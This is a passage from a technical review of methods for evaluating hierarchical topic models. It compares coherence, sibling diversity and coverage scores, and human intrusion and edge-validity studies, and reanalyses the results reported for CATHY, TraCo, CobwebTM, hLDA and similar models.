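Reporting relatedness and repetition side by side avoids that problem. High coherence and high diversity together don't show that parent and child differ in granularity, or level of detail, although Wu and colleagues argue that they do. A topic with the words "game, team, season" and another with "match, club, league" would probably score well on both measures, but neither is more specific than the other. Football and Baseball could also pass as parent and child if their word lists contained fewer of the words common to all sports.

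### Which of the two is the parent?

None of these measures depends on which topic is the parent. Cosine similarity and NPMI are symmetric, and so are averages of NPMI over word pairs and counts of the words two lists share. If we reversed every edge in TraCo's trees, putting the specific topics above the general ones, its coherence and diversity scores would stay the same.

HyHTM uses hyperbolic embeddings, in which general words tend to lie near the center of a ball and specific ones near its edge. The distance between two words is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which word is more general. Their positions relative to the center could suggest this, but HyHTM's reweighting only uses which words are close to each other.

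Conditional probability does depend on the order of the two words. In the earlier example, 80% of the documents with "pitcher" also contain "game" (40 of 50), but only 20% of the documents with "game" contain "pitcher" (40 of 200). This suggests that "game" is the broader word.

However, the direction comes entirely from how common the words are:

p(x | y) / p(y | x) = p(x) / p(y)

The more frequent word therefore always comes out as the parent. Suppose "dog" occurs in 100 documents, "vertebrate" in 5, and both in 4. Then 80% of the documents that mention vertebrates also mention dogs, but only 4% of those that mention dogs also mention vertebrates, so "dog" would be the parent of "vertebrate". Unlike a plain count, conditional probability also shows how much of one word's use falls within the other's. This share has to be compared with a baseline, because a word that occurs in 90% of all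 documents will occur in about 90% of the documents that contain any unrelated word.

Viegas and colleagues use a coherence score with a similar asymmetry. It divides a weight for the documents containing both words of a pair by a weight for the first word alone, so swapping the words changes the result. They apply it within single topics. One could also apply it between a parent and its child, taking one word from each, but it too would be sensitive to how common each word is.

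The same idea can be applied to whole topics by measuring what share of the child's documents also belong to the parent. In many models, though, the result is fixed in advance. In CobwebTM, every document under a child is also under its parent, so the share is always 100%. The algorithm also calculates the share of a parent's documents that each child holds, but it uses this to build the tree, not to evaluate it. In hLDA, a document's path to a child always runs through the parent. TraCo calculates a document's higher-level topics from its lower-level ones, so the parent's presence is not independent evidence that the two topics are related. A real test would have to determine separately whether each document is about the parent's subject, for instance by asking people.

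Entailment tests, which ask whether being about football implies being about sport, check the direction more directly than conditional probability or topic specialization.

### Related, part of or kind of

A broader topic can be related to a narrower one in different ways. One of TraCo's trees, from the NYT collection, has a topic about Covid with topics about symptoms, lockdowns and vaccines below it, and the vaccine topic has children about boosters and antibodies. A booster is a kind of vaccine, but symptoms are an aspect of the disease, a lockdown is a response to it, and the body makes antibodies after vaccination. These words are likely to occur together in news articles, so coherence could be high on every edge, even though only the edge between vaccines and boosters would pass a test for "is a kind of".

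Whether a child topic must be a kind of its parent depends on the tree's purpose. Austin and colleagues give Football and Olympics as natural subtopics of Sports. The Olympics are not a kind of sport, but someone browsing a newspaper archive would expect to find them under Sports. If being related is enough, though, almost anything that appears in the same articles can count as a child. A topic about knee injuries might fit under Sports or Medicine, and coherence scores would be higher under whichever parent shares more documents with it in that collection.

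Conversely, a correct edge can join topics that share few words. *Method and system for measuring the quality of a hierarchy* (2003), a patent application about sorting documents into categories, gives the example of Chess and Soccer under Entertainment. People find this grouping reasonable, but a program may find no common words that suggest the two belong together. If articles about chess rarely use the top words of the Entertainment topic, the edge will have low affinity and low coherence, even though chess is a form of entertainment.

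## Are sibling topics distinct from one another?

None of the parent–child scores compares a parent's children with each other. If Sport had five children that were all copies of Football, each edge would keep the original's affinity of 0.76, but readers would find the same topic five times. Wu and colleagues point out that parent–child diversity can't detect this, because children can repeat one another without repeating their parent. They therefore also report sibling diversity, which is higher when siblings share fewer top words.

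### One name, several formulas

With three top words each, Football has "goal, game, team" and Baseball has "pitcher, game, team". The two lists have six entries and four distinct words. Two of these words, "goal" and "pitcher", appear in only one list. Papers combine these counts in at least three ways:

distinct words / all entries = 4/6 = 0.67

words in exactly one sibling / distinct words = 2/4 = 0.50

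words in exactly one sibling / all entries = 2/6 = 0.33

*A Query-Driven Topic Model* (Fang, He and Procter, 2021) uses the share of distinct words among the top 25 words of each sibling. *CobwebTM* uses the formula that gives 0.50. Wu and colleagues calculate sibling diversity the same way as parent–child diversity, so they probably use the formula that gives 0.33.

*A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) describes another score, topic uniqueness, which gives each list entry 1 divided by the number of lists its word appears in, then averages over all entries. "Goal" and "pitcher" count 1 each, and the four entries for "game" and "team" count ½ each, so the average is 4/6. The score always equals the share of distinct words, because a word that appears in k lists adds k × 1/k = 1 to the total.

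The formulas differ more when there are many siblings. The table gives their values for ten siblings with ten top words each.

| Formula | Five siblings identical, the rest with no shared words | One word shared by all ten, no other overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct / all entries | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| In exactly one / distinct | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| In exactly one / all entries | 0.50 | 0.90 |

CobwebTM's formula penalizes copies only lightly because five identical lists add only ten words to its denominator. The share of distinct words is hard to compare across families because its minimum depends on the number of siblings. Two identical topics score 0.50 and ten identical topics score 0.10, so a score of 0.50 means complete repetition in a family of two but only partial repetition in a family of ten.

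The survey also objects that some topics naturally share words, which all these formulas penalize. Football and Baseball share "game" and "team" because both are sports. According to Blei and colleagues, such words belong in the parent, but under Wang and colleagues' additive rule, the children should have them too. *CobwebTM* underlines words that appear in several topics on a level of its example trees to highlight what siblings have in common, but its diversity score counts those words against the tree.

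### Diverse siblings in incoherent trees

TraCo had the highest sibling diversity on all five collections that Wu and colleagues tested, from 0.894 to 0.972. The other seven models ranged from 0.193 to 0.824. On *New York Times* articles, NGHTM had almost the same parent–child coherence as TraCo (−0.026 versus −0.021), but its sibling diversity was 0.351, compared with 0.946 for TraCo. On NeurIPS papers, NGHTM's child topics overlapped less with their parents than HyperMiner's did, but more with each other.

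TraCo leads partly because of the component that pulls child topics toward their parents. This component also spreads the children across the parents, so they don't cluster around a few. Without it, sibling diversity on Wikipedia articles fell from 0.960 to 0.452.

*CobwebTM* later compared five models on newsgroup posts, news articles and questions about programming. BERTopic groups documents, then merges the groups into a tree. Its two versions in the comparison use different clustering methods. BoxTM represents topics as boxes in an embedding space. CobwebTM adds documents one at a time to a growing tree. Each cell gives sibling diversity, parent–child coherence and the coherence of individual topics.

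| Model | 20 Newsgroups | AG News | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic-HDBSCAN | 0.600, 0.045, 0.161 | 0.913, 0.031, 0.101 | 0.891, 0.036, 0.130 |
| BERTopic-KMeans | 0.875, 0.091, 0.169 | 0.856, 0.005, 0.067 | 0.940, 0.041, 0.125 |
| TraCo | 0.941, −0.038, 0.155 | 0.862, −0.043, −0.107 | 0.913, −0.156, −0.040 |
| BoxTM | 0.993, 0.055, 0.047 | 0.998, 0.005, 0.002 | 0.996, 0.022, 0.019 |
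| CobwebTM | 0.958, 0.141, 0.206 | 0.942, 0.027, 0.108 | 0.959, 0.073, 0.131 |

BoxTM has the most diverse siblings on every collection, but the words within its topics are barely related. *CobwebTM* attributes this to splitting subjects too finely. A simpler explanation may be that lists of unrelated words rarely overlap. If five siblings each had ten words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 5,000, their expected diversity would be about 0.996, which is within BoxTM's range. *CobwebTM* found unrelated words, such as "butcher" and "boulder", in the same topic in the trees of BoxTM and TraCo.

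On the newsgroup posts, BERTopic-HDBSCAN's topics are more coherent than TraCo's, but its sibling topics repeat each other far more. CobwebTM has the highest topic coherence on all three collections, though it leads by only 0.001 on Stack Exchange. It comes second to BoxTM on sibling diversity. The paper says CobwebTM also has the highest parent–child coherence on all three, but on AG News it scored 0.027 and BERTopic-HDBSCAN scored 0.031.

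These diversity scores aren't comparable with those of Wu and colleagues. For TraCo on newsgroup posts, Wu and colleagues reported 0.894, while *CobwebTM* reports 0.941. Different formulas alone could explain the gap. If every repeated word appeared in exactly two siblings, a score of 0.894 by the formula Wu and colleagues probably used would be 0.94 by *CobwebTM*'s.

The way top words are chosen also affects how distinct siblings appear. CobwebTM and BERTopic rank a topic's words by their frequency in the topic multiplied by a weight that is lower for words common across all topics. Siblings therefore share fewer listed words than they would if words were ranked by frequency alone, even if each topic contains the same documents in both cases.

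### The same subtopic five times

Viegas and colleagues proposed two scores that compare topics within a branch, meaning a main topic and its subtopics, and between branches. Uniqueness takes two topics and divides the number of words that appear in only one of them by the total number of entries, then averages over pairs. In their example, "data, mining, statistics, learning, algorithms" and "data, science, analysis, learning, algorithms" share three words, so four of the ten entries are unique and the score is 0.4. (The printed formula also divides by the number of distinct words, but then no pair of five-word topics could score above 0.1, and most of the reported values are close to 1.)

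The second score, Semantic Hierarchical Structure (SHS), is the distance between sibling topics' averaged word embeddings. Unlike Uniqueness, it can also detect siblings that repeat the same subject in different words.

The scores were most useful on hLDA's tree for a collection of WhatsApp reviews. One branch contained the subtopic "community, region, relative, shift, expanding, bye, news, brought, seamlessly, displays" five times. Other subtopics in the branch began with one to four different words, such as "bug" or "code, constant, reliable", and then repeated the same list. With ten words per topic, hLDA's Uniqueness within branches was 0.60, while the other three models scored at least 0.99. Pairwise Uniqueness in this branch would average only about 0.2, so the rest of the tree must have been less repetitive.

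None of this shows in the average NPMI, because it counts the repeated subtopic as five separate topics. The subtopic had an NPMI of about 0.58 and the average for hLDA's tree was 0.61, so the copies slightly lowered the average here, but five copies of an especially coherent topic would have raised it.

Uniqueness also depends on how many words per topic are compared. On a collection of tweets, hLDA scored 0.91 with five words per topic and 0.79 with ten. Its topics differed mainly in their first few words, so the shorter lists left out much of the repetition.

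### Distances within and between branches

Viegas and colleagues say SHS distances within a branch should be small but mark the largest as best, and neither rule works on its own. Comparing these distances with those between branches is more informative, just as hierarchical affinity compares children with non-children. The table gives both distances for two collections, using ten words per topic, with the within-branch value first in each cell. c-CluHTM is a version of CluHTM that uses embeddings from the language model BERT, and HPAM is an older probabilistic model.

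| Model | WhatsApp: Uniqueness | WhatsApp: SHS | 20 Newsgroups: Uniqueness | 20 Newsgroups: SHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-CluHTM | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.25, 0.27 | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.28, 0.43 |
| f-CluHTM | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.32, 0.44 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.32, 0.53 |
| hLDA | 0.60, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.13 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.26, 0.28 |
| HPAM | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.94, 0.91 | 0.30, 0.31 |

For SHS, f-CluHTM has the largest gap on eleven of the twelve datasets, and c-CluHTM has the largest on the other. hLDA's gap is never larger than 0.02, so its topics are about as close to topics in other branches as to those in their own. The gaps support the authors' preference for f-CluHTM better than the large distances within its branches do, since unrelated subtopics would also produce large distances.

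Distances within branches were not always smaller than those between branches, although the paper states that they were. HPAM's SHS on WhatsApp is one exception, and for Uniqueness the expected order often reverses. On eleven of the twelve datasets, c-CluHTM's topics shared slightly more words with topics in other branches than with those in their own. This may be because the algorithm divides each topic's documents into subtopics separately. It can keep one topic's subtopics apart, but it doesn't check whether another branch uses the same words.

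A large SHS gap doesn't rule out duplicate topics either. If each branch contained one topic repeated five times, distances within branches would be 0, and the gap could be very large. Measuring uniqueness would reveal the repetition.

### Siblings that don't belong together

Siblings with nothing in common get a perfect diversity score. Suppose Elections, a child of Politics with the top words "vote, law, campaign", switched places with Baseball. Sport's children would then be Football and Elections, and the share of distinct words in their lists would rise from 0.67 to 1, even though the tree would be worse.

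Shuffling children among parents usually raises sibling diversity, because topics from different subjects share fewer words than topics from the same subject. A random tree may well therefore score higher on diversity than a good one. If a model's siblings overlap as little as random topics from the same level, their word lists provide no evidence that they belong together.

Research on taxonomies, which arrange named categories instead of word distributions, often assesses whether siblings belong together separately from whether they are distinct. *EvoTaxo* (2026) uses a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how coherent a group of siblings is, and separately how clearly a reader could tell them apart. *TaxoAdapt* (2025) checks whether siblings form a coherent set with the same level of specificity. Football, Baseball and the 1998 World Cup final would fail that test because the last is a single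 match, even if their word lists hardly overlapped.

### Do the children cover the parent?

No overlap measure can detect a missing child topic. If Sport had only Football below it, no sibling could repeat Football's words, and sibling diversity would be 1 or undefined. Deleting a child that shares words with its siblings can raise the score, even if it was the only one covering an important part of the subject. Fang and colleagues leave out subtopics that make up less than 0.5% of the collection before they calculate diversity. That is reasonable if nobody wants to read about such small subtopics, but readers can't tell from the score what was left out.

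For topics, one could measure coverage as the largest part of the parent's word distribution that its children can add up to:

coverage(p) = max Σ a_c, with a_c ≥ 0 and Σ a_c · φ_c(w) ≤ φₚ(w) for every word w

Here a_c is the weight of child c, and both sums run over the children of p. In the toy tree, Sport has a coverage of 0.5 because Football and Baseball can account for half of it. With real topics, the rule would need some tolerance, because a child with even one word absent from the parent would get a weight of 0.

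A third child made up of 55% "game" and 45% "team" would raise coverage to 1. The share of distinct words would fall from 0.67 to 0.50, while CobwebTM's diversity score would stay at 0.50. The new child might be a real subtopic about sports in general or a collection of leftover words. A child that copied Sport would also raise coverage to 1, so coverage should be paired with a check for repetition.

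Coverage can be meaningless if it counts documents instead of words. In CobwebTM's tree, every document under a parent is also under one of its children, so coverage is always complete. *TaxoAdapt* uses a less circular test on taxonomies of research papers. A language model estimates what portion of the papers relevant to a parent topic are covered by its children together.

*Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) also reports a coverage score, but for the whole collection. A subject label in the collection counts as covered if its cosine similarity to any leaf of the taxonomy is at least 0.6. The leaf doesn't have to be under the right parent, so full coverage is possible even if every parent lacks some of its proper children.

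### Combining the scores

Topics can easily be diverse without being related, so some papers multiply measures of the two. To score branches, *Hierarchical Topic Evaluation* (Nagda, James and colleagues, 2021) pools the words of a parent and its child and multiplies the coherence of the pooled words by their diversity. To score levels, it does the same for all topics on a level. The overall score is the average of the branch and level scores. On one set of Reuters news articles, hLDA and TSNTM both scored 0.356 overall, but hLDA did better on levels (0.382 to 0.347) and TSNTM did better on branches (0.366 to 0.331). The level score doesn't distinguish repeated topics that are siblings from those with different parents.

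Fang and colleagues multiply sibling diversity by what they call cohesion, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a parent topic and its subtopic. Their model finds a topic for a user's query and divides that topic into subtopics. They compared the model with hLDA on newsgroup posts, short news texts and web search snippets.

| Collection | hLDA: diversity × cohesion | Query-driven model: diversity × cohesion |
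|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.94 × 0.54 = 0.51 | 0.71 × 0.79 = 0.56 |
| TagMyNews | 0.93 × 0.53 = 0.49 | 0.68 × 0.79 = 0.54 |
| SearchSnippets | 0.86 × 0.49 = 0.42 | 0.74 × 0.76 = 0.56 |

hLDA has more diverse subtopics on all three collections, but the query-driven model wins on the product. How much this means depends on whether one unit of diversity is worth as much as one unit of cohesion. If diversity counted twice, by squaring it, hLDA would win on the newsgroup posts (0.48 to 0.40) and on TagMyNews. There is also no random baseline for cohesion, so it is unclear whether hLDA's 0.54 is better than unrelated topics would get.

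The query-driven model has an advantage on cohesion because it builds subtopics only from words already assigned to the parent. For the query "for sale", the parent's top words were "sell, sale, original, sold, interested, included, price, offer, box, cd", and one subtopic repeated eight of them. This repetition raises cohesion, and sibling diversity doesn't measure overlap between a subtopic and its parent. A parent with a single child that copied it exactly would score 1 on both measures and on their product.

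## Do people agree that a child topic belongs under its parent?

A reader would easily see that a child topic copies its parent, or that topics about music and school don't belong under one about the army, so several research groups have shown their trees to people. Most of their studies build on the intrusion tasks that *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced for flat lists of topics. In an intrusion task, a judge sees a few items that an algorithm grouped and one that it did not, and tries to find the intruder. This should be easy if the group makes sense. For example, most people pick "apple" from the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow".

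Chang and colleagues used two intrusion tasks. In word intrusion, the judge sees a topic's five most probable words and an intruder that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. In topic intrusion, the judge reads the title and first sentences of a document and sees four topics. The model assigns three of them the highest probabilities in that document, and the fourth is a random choice from the topics with low probability there. Eight workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, completed each task.

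The correlated topic model, which usually predicted unseen documents best, did worst in word intrusion. Chang and colleagues suggest that some of its intruders may have come from closely related topics, which would make them harder to find. A model's score therefore depends on the choice of intruders as well as its topics.

Neither version involves a parent topic. *Self-supervised Topic Taxonomy Discovery in the Box Embedding Space* (2024), the paper that introduced BoxTM, still used the document version. Ten graduate students saw news articles, each with four topics from one level of the tree. They agreed fairly well with each other (a kappa of 0.607, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and BoxTM did best overall. But none of the questions depended on the edges between parent and child topics.

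### An intruder among the children

Wang and colleagues adapted topic intrusion to trees in 2013. Their judges saw a parent topic and four candidate children, each represented by its five top phrases. Three candidates were children of that parent in the algorithm's tree, and the fourth was an intruder. Judges could pick the intruder or say they couldn't choose.

The trees came from titles of computer science papers, and the judges were nine graduate students in the field. Wang and colleagues compared their method, CATHY, with hierarchical Pachinko allocation (hPAM), an older topic model, and with spectral clustering, which grouped phrases that often occurred in the same titles. They also included a version of CATHY with a simpler rule for ranking phrases and a version of hPAM that reranked its words. The table covers the three levels that all five methods produced.

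| Method | Found the intruder | Gave an answer | Correct among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATHY | 82.2% (74 of 90) | 89 of 90 | 83% |
| CATHY, simpler ranking | 78.9% (71 of 90) | 88 of 90 | 81% |
| Spectral clustering | 38.9% (35 of 90) | 59 of 90 | 59% |
| hPAM | 34.4% (31 of 90) | 68 of 90 | 46% |
| hPAM, reranked | 32.2% (29 of 90) | 65 of 90 | 45% |

Judges who guessed on every question would find the intruder 25% of the time, and spectral clustering and hPAM seem to have done little better than that. But judges were not simply guessing on spectral clustering. They declined to answer about a third of its questions and were right on 59% of the rest. They probably skipped the hardest questions, so 59% is too generous.

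### Ten questions per method

The paper gives only percentages, but one can work out the counts. With nine judges, the number of answers per method should be a multiple of nine, and 90 is the smallest multiple that fits the percentages for three levels, which makes ten questions per method. Wang and colleagues also report results for four levels, which hPAM doesn't produce, and those percentages fit 180 answers, or 20 questions. Ten questions for each of the two hPAM versions and 20 for each of the other three methods add up to 80, the number of topic intrusion questions in the study.

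Nine judges answering the same question are not nine independent tests of the tree. If the intruder is obvious, all nine will find it, and if one of the real children is badly placed, many will make the same mistake. The 90 answers are worth about

90 / (1 + 8ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two judges' answers to the same question. The table gives 95% margins of error for three values of ρ, in percentage points. They are rough, because the usual formula is not very accurate for such small samples.

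| ρ | Equivalent independent answers | CATHY (82.2%) | Spectral clustering (38.9%) | hPAM (34.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | ±8 | ±10 | ±10 |
| 0.5 | 18 | ±18 | ±23 | ±22 |
| 1 | 10 | ±24 | ±30 | ±29 |

CATHY leads spectral clustering by 43 points, with a margin of error between 13 and 38 points depending on ρ. The lead is probably real, but it could be modest or enormous. The smaller differences mean very little, since CATHY beat its simpler version by only three answers out of 90, and spectral clustering beat hPAM by four.

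These margins also don't account for how a second run of the same algorithm might have produced better or worse families. Each method produced one tree from one collection, and only six topics in a three-level tree had children: the root and the five topics below it.

### Judges see labels, not topics

Judges can only evaluate the words or phrases they are shown. hPAM's database topic began with "data, design, server, database", while CATHY's began with "query processing" and "database systems". hPAM might have done better if its topics had been shown as phrases, even with the same topics and parent-child links.

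The two versions of CATHY show how much this could matter. Subtracting the three-level counts from the four-level counts isolates the questions about the deepest level. Judges found the intruder in 67 of 90 of these cases (74%) for the full version and in 40 of 90 (44%) for the simpler one. Both versions divide topics into subtopics the same way, but they select and rank phrases differently. Each result again comes from ten questions, and the two sets were different, so some of the gap may be chance. But a researcher who saw only the 44% might have concluded that the deepest edges were bad, when the labels may have been the problem.

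Wang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable and Robust Construction of Topical Hierarchies*, removed this difference by selecting and ranking phrases the same way for every method. They compared STROD, a faster method based on tensor decomposition, with CATHY, hPAM and splitLDA, which repeatedly splits the collection and fits a flat topic model to each part. They built the trees from paper titles and news articles. Three judges with a background in computer science answered 160 topic intrusion questions, or 20 per method per collection if evenly divided.

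A method got credit only for questions that the judges answered both correctly and consistently. If this means that all three had to find the intruder, guessing would succeed on only 1 in 64 questions (¼ × ¼ × ¼), so scores from this study aren't comparable with those from 2013. STROD was among the best methods. It did better than splitLDA at topic intrusion, but the two were similar at phrase intrusion, where judges look for a phrase that belongs to a sibling topic. Wang, Liu and colleagues expected that similarity, because the two methods find topics on a single level in much the same way. The result suggests that topic intrusion can detect differences between trees that don't show up in the quality of individual topics.

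### How hard is the intruder to find?

Wang and colleagues print an example from the 2013 study. The parent topic has the phrases "database systems, data management, query processing, management system, data system". The first of the four candidate children, which begins with "web search, search engine, semantic web", is the intruder. Each of the other three repeats one of the parent's phrases exactly ("data management", "query processing" or "management system"). The intruder shares no words with the parent, so a judge who knew nothing about computer science could find it by matching words.

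Such repetition between parent and child is expected in CATHY's trees, where a parent's phrase counts are the sums of its children's. But a high score can then come from the same overlap that hierarchical affinity measures. Even a child that merely copied its parent would be very easy to recognize as a real child.

The judge may not need the parent. The three real children in the example are all about databases, so "web search" would stand out even if the parent were hidden or were a topic about speech recognition. A tree could attach every group of siblings to the wrong parent and still score well, as long as judges looked for the odd one out among the candidates. Showing some judges the candidates without the parent would test this. Only the difference in accuracy between the two groups of judges would be evidence about the parent-child edges.

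How closely the intruder is related to the parent also matters. Suppose Sport has the children Football, Baseball and Tennis. Elections clearly doesn't belong with them, so using it as the intruder would only reveal very bad edges. An intruder about sports injuries, taken from a branch about medicine, would test whether the tree separates Sport from Medicine where people would. Most topics in a large tree are unrelated to any given parent, so random intruders will usually be easy to spot.

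Wang and colleagues don't say how they chose the intruders for topic intrusion. In their phrase intrusion task, the intruder always came from a sibling topic, as in "data mining, association rules, logic programs, data streams", where the answer is "logic programs". For CATHY, judges found the intruder in 57.2% of phrase intrusion questions and 82.2% of topic intrusion questions. The closer intruder may explain only part of this difference, because a single phrase also contains less information than a list of five.

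Each topic intrusion question also combines three edges. If one of the real children is misplaced, the judge has two plausible intruders, and the researcher learns from a wrong answer only that something was confusing. Reporting which child the judges picked by mistake would help. If seven of nine judges pick the same real child, its edge is probably bad.

### Many judgments, but no parent

The largest of these studies, Shi and Weninger's *Scalable Models for Computing Hierarchies in Information Networks* (2018), didn't ask about parents. Their method, HDTM, builds trees in which every node is an actual document, such as a web page or a paper, and every edge follows a link between two documents. To evaluate it, they showed Mechanical Turk workers up to seven titles from one group in the tree and one title from elsewhere in the collection. The group consisted of siblings for HDTM and documents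 assigned to the same leaf for hLDA.

Shi and Weninger wrote 50 questions for each of 14 combinations of model and collection, and mixed in easy questions with known answers, where the intruder was obvious. They did not pay workers who got fewer than 80% of the easy questions right, and discarded their answers. This removed 58% of the 31,494 judgments, leaving 13,165, or about 19 per question.

HDTM did best in most comparisons, although other models fitted the documents much better, as measured by likelihood. All models scored low on research papers, probably because most workers weren't computer scientists and couldn't tell the topics of the titles apart. Filtering out careless workers can't fix that problem, but Wang and colleagues avoided it by recruiting computer science students.

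Judges never see the parent, so these results measure only whether siblings seem to belong together. If a group of papers about spam filters were placed under a paper about translation, the score wouldn't change. The test could also penalize children that do belong under their parent. With one setting, Shi and Weninger expect HDTM to place the Wikipedia articles "Alexi Giannoulias", about a politician, and "Honest Leadership and Open Government Act" directly under the one on Barack Obama. The two have little to do with each other, so a judge who saw only the children might pick one as an intruder, but might accept both after seeing the parent.

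### Asking about the edge

Some researchers ask judges more directly whether a child belongs under its parent. Mehrotra and Yilmaz (2017), in *Extracting Hierarchies of Search Tasks & Subtasks via a Bayesian Nonparametric Approach*, did this for trees of search queries instead of topics. For example, the task of planning a wedding has subtasks such as finding a dress or choosing invitation cards. They picked a random parent and one of its children, and showed judges five queries from the parent and two from the child. Judges rated how valid the subtask was given the parent task, and whether it was useful for completing that task. The table gives the results in percent.

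| Method | Valid | Somewhat valid | Not valid | Useful | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and Yilmaz's method | 81 | 8 | 11 | 67 | 8 | 25 |
| Supervised task detection | 69 | 19 | 12 | 52 | 17 | 31 |
| Bayesian community detection | 51 | 17 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 40 |
| Bayesian agglomerative clustering | 49 | 21 | 30 | 43 | 20 | 37 |

The new method leads the supervised one by 12 points on valid subtasks, but the lead shrinks to one point, 89% to 88%, if we count "somewhat valid" as acceptable. The two methods made about the same number of clear mistakes and differed mainly in how often judges rated a subtask only "somewhat valid". The new method still leads by 6 points on usefulness when we count "somewhat useful" as acceptable.

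Each method received 300 judgments. Three judges rated each pair and the majority vote decided, so each percentage probably describes 100 edges. That is ten times as many questions as in the three-level comparison of CATHY, and each question concerns a single edge. With 100 edges, the margin of error for 81% would be about 8 points.

It is unclear how low a bad tree would score, because Mehrotra and Yilmaz didn't include pairs with a randomly chosen parent. A parent in these trees also contains all of its children's queries, so some of the five queries that represented the parent may have come from the child the judges were evaluating, which would make the pair look more closely related. For topics, this would be like adding some of Football's top words to Sport's before asking whether the two are related.

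In Eshima and Mochihashi's "Vertical" task, workers on Mechanical Turk sorted four child topics into two groups, each representing a parent. They saw every topic as four words drawn at random from its top words. Guessing would place half of the children correctly. Because workers had to decide which parent fit each child better, they couldn't rely only on similarities among the children, as they could in an intrusion task.

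The topics came from BBC news, which Eshima and Mochihashi chose because workers can understand it without special knowledge. They removed workers who failed a check question, as well as the fastest and slowest 10%, which left 900 observations. They compared five models, including two versions of their own, ihLDA, so each model had 180 observations if these were divided evenly. In this task and two others, ihLDA's results were better than those of the worst existing model, and either better than or statistically indistinguishable from those of the best.

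nCRP also did well, even though it had split the collection into hundreds of small topics. Eshima and Mochihashi attribute its performance to these very specific topics. This is plausible, because a narrow topic about one film or one football match is easy to sort under the right parent. A tree can therefore do well at sorting even if it has far more branches than anyone would want to read. How difficult the task is also depends on the two parents. Sorting topics between Sport and Politics is much easier than between Politics and Law, and a child that belongs under neither parent still has to go somewhere.

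Their other new task, "Horizontal", tests whether siblings differ. Workers saw four sets of words from topics with the same parent. Some topics supplied more than one set, and workers grouped the sets they thought came from the same topic. If siblings are too similar, workers can't tell which sets belong together. The task produced 620 observations.

Viegas and colleagues asked seventeen computer science students to compare trees that c-CluHTM and hLDA built from five collections of app and travel reviews. The students rated from 1 to 5 how coherent the main topics were with their subtopics and how much they repeated each other, then answered the same two questions about the subtopics alone. About 82% of the responses called c-CluHTM's main topics and subtopics very coherent with each other, compared with about 9% for hLDA. The gap was much smaller for the subtopics alone, at 56% for c-CluHTM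 and 36% for hLDA. About a third of the responses called hLDA's subtopics very redundant, which fits its WhatsApp tree, where one subtopic appeared five times.

The students saw only the two main topics with the highest NPMI from each tree, along with their two best subtopics. The ratings therefore cover the best part of each tree and are weak evidence about a typical edge. *ProxAnn* (2025), a study of flat topics, selected topics at random for its judges. Seventeen students rating five collections would give 85 responses per question, but no whole number out of 85 gives the reported 81.7%, so the number of responses behind the percentages is uncertain.

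Ratings of this kind can also depend on the quality of the topics themselves, not just the edges between them. Someone who can't make sense of a topic is unlikely to rate it as coherent with its parent, so hLDA may have received low ratings because of bad topics rather than bad edges. Similarly, judges in an intrusion task can't find the intruder if the real children are incomprehensible. Researchers could separate the two problems by first asking judges to name each topic, then evaluating the edges between topics that most judges could name.

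### Which question tests the edge?

The table compares what the different tasks can detect.

| Task | Would judges notice a wrong parent? | Would they notice a reversed edge? | Success by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the intruder among four children | Only if they use the parent | Unlikely | 25% |
| Find the intruder among documents | No, the parent is hidden | No | 12.5% with eight titles, more with fewer |
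| Sort children between two parents | Yes, if the other parent fits better | Unlikely | 50% per child |
| Rate a parent and its subtopics | Yes, but not always which edge is wrong | Unlikely, if the question is about coherence | No fixed rate |
| Say whether one child is a valid part of one parent | Yes | Yes, if they take the wording seriously | No fixed rate |

Intrusion tasks mainly test whether topics are related. If a tree had Football at the top and Sport, Baseball and Tennis below it, judges would still pick Elections as the intruder, even though Football should not be the parent. Sorting has the same weakness, because people can match related topics without thinking about which is broader. Only the answer to Mehrotra and Yilmaz's question depends on which topic is the parent, since planning a wedding is not a subtask of choosing invitation cards.

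That direct question is the best of these designs for checking whether a particular child belongs under a particular parent. It needs to state the relation the tree is supposed to represent, as in "Is this a kind of sport?" or "Would you look for this under Sport?" It also needs comparison pairs, because some judges will say yes to anything that sounds related. A researcher could mix the real edges with reversed edges and with pairs that join a child to the most similar other parent. If judges accepted 80% of the real edges but also 70% of the reversed ones, their answers would show that the topics are related, but not that the tree has them in the right order.

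For a fixed number of judgments, it is usually better to cover more edges than to assign more judges to each edge. With ρ at 0.5, nine judges on ten questions give the equivalent of 18 independent answers, while three judges on 30 questions give the equivalent of 45. CATHY's tree was small enough that sampling was unnecessary. Its first three levels contain 25 edges, five below the root and four below each of the next five topics. Three judges could have evaluated all of them with 75 judgments, fewer than the 90 answers that Wang and colleagues collected for ten questions.

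## Do automatic scores agree with people, known taxonomies and repeated runs?

People can check all 25 edges of one small tree, but a study that runs eight models on five collections produces forty trees, some with hundreds of topics. Researchers therefore rely mostly on automatic scores. A score is useful only if it agrees with independent evidence, such as readers' judgments or categories that people drew up for another purpose. It should also be higher for real edges than for random ones, and the algorithm should produce much the same tree on each run.

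### Scores and readers

Most of the evidence on agreement with readers concerns single topics, not the edges between them. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), Hoyle, Goel and colleagues reviewed forty papers on neural topic models. All forty claimed more coherent topics than earlier models without systematically asking people to judge them. Hoyle and colleagues then trained two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, and the older flat model LDA on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. At least fifteen online workers per topic rated how related its top words were or tried to spot an added word that didn't belong.

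D-VAE clearly scored highest on NPMI, but the workers' results were less decisive. They were better at finding intruders in D-VAE's topics but rated LDA's topics higher. The rank correlation between a topic's NPMI and its human score ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task, the collection and the texts used to count word pairs.

Hoyle and colleagues tested what such a correlation means for comparing models by repeatedly drawing two random sets of 50 topics and treating them as the output of two models. Between 31% and 48% of the significant differences in NPMI had no matching difference in the human scores.

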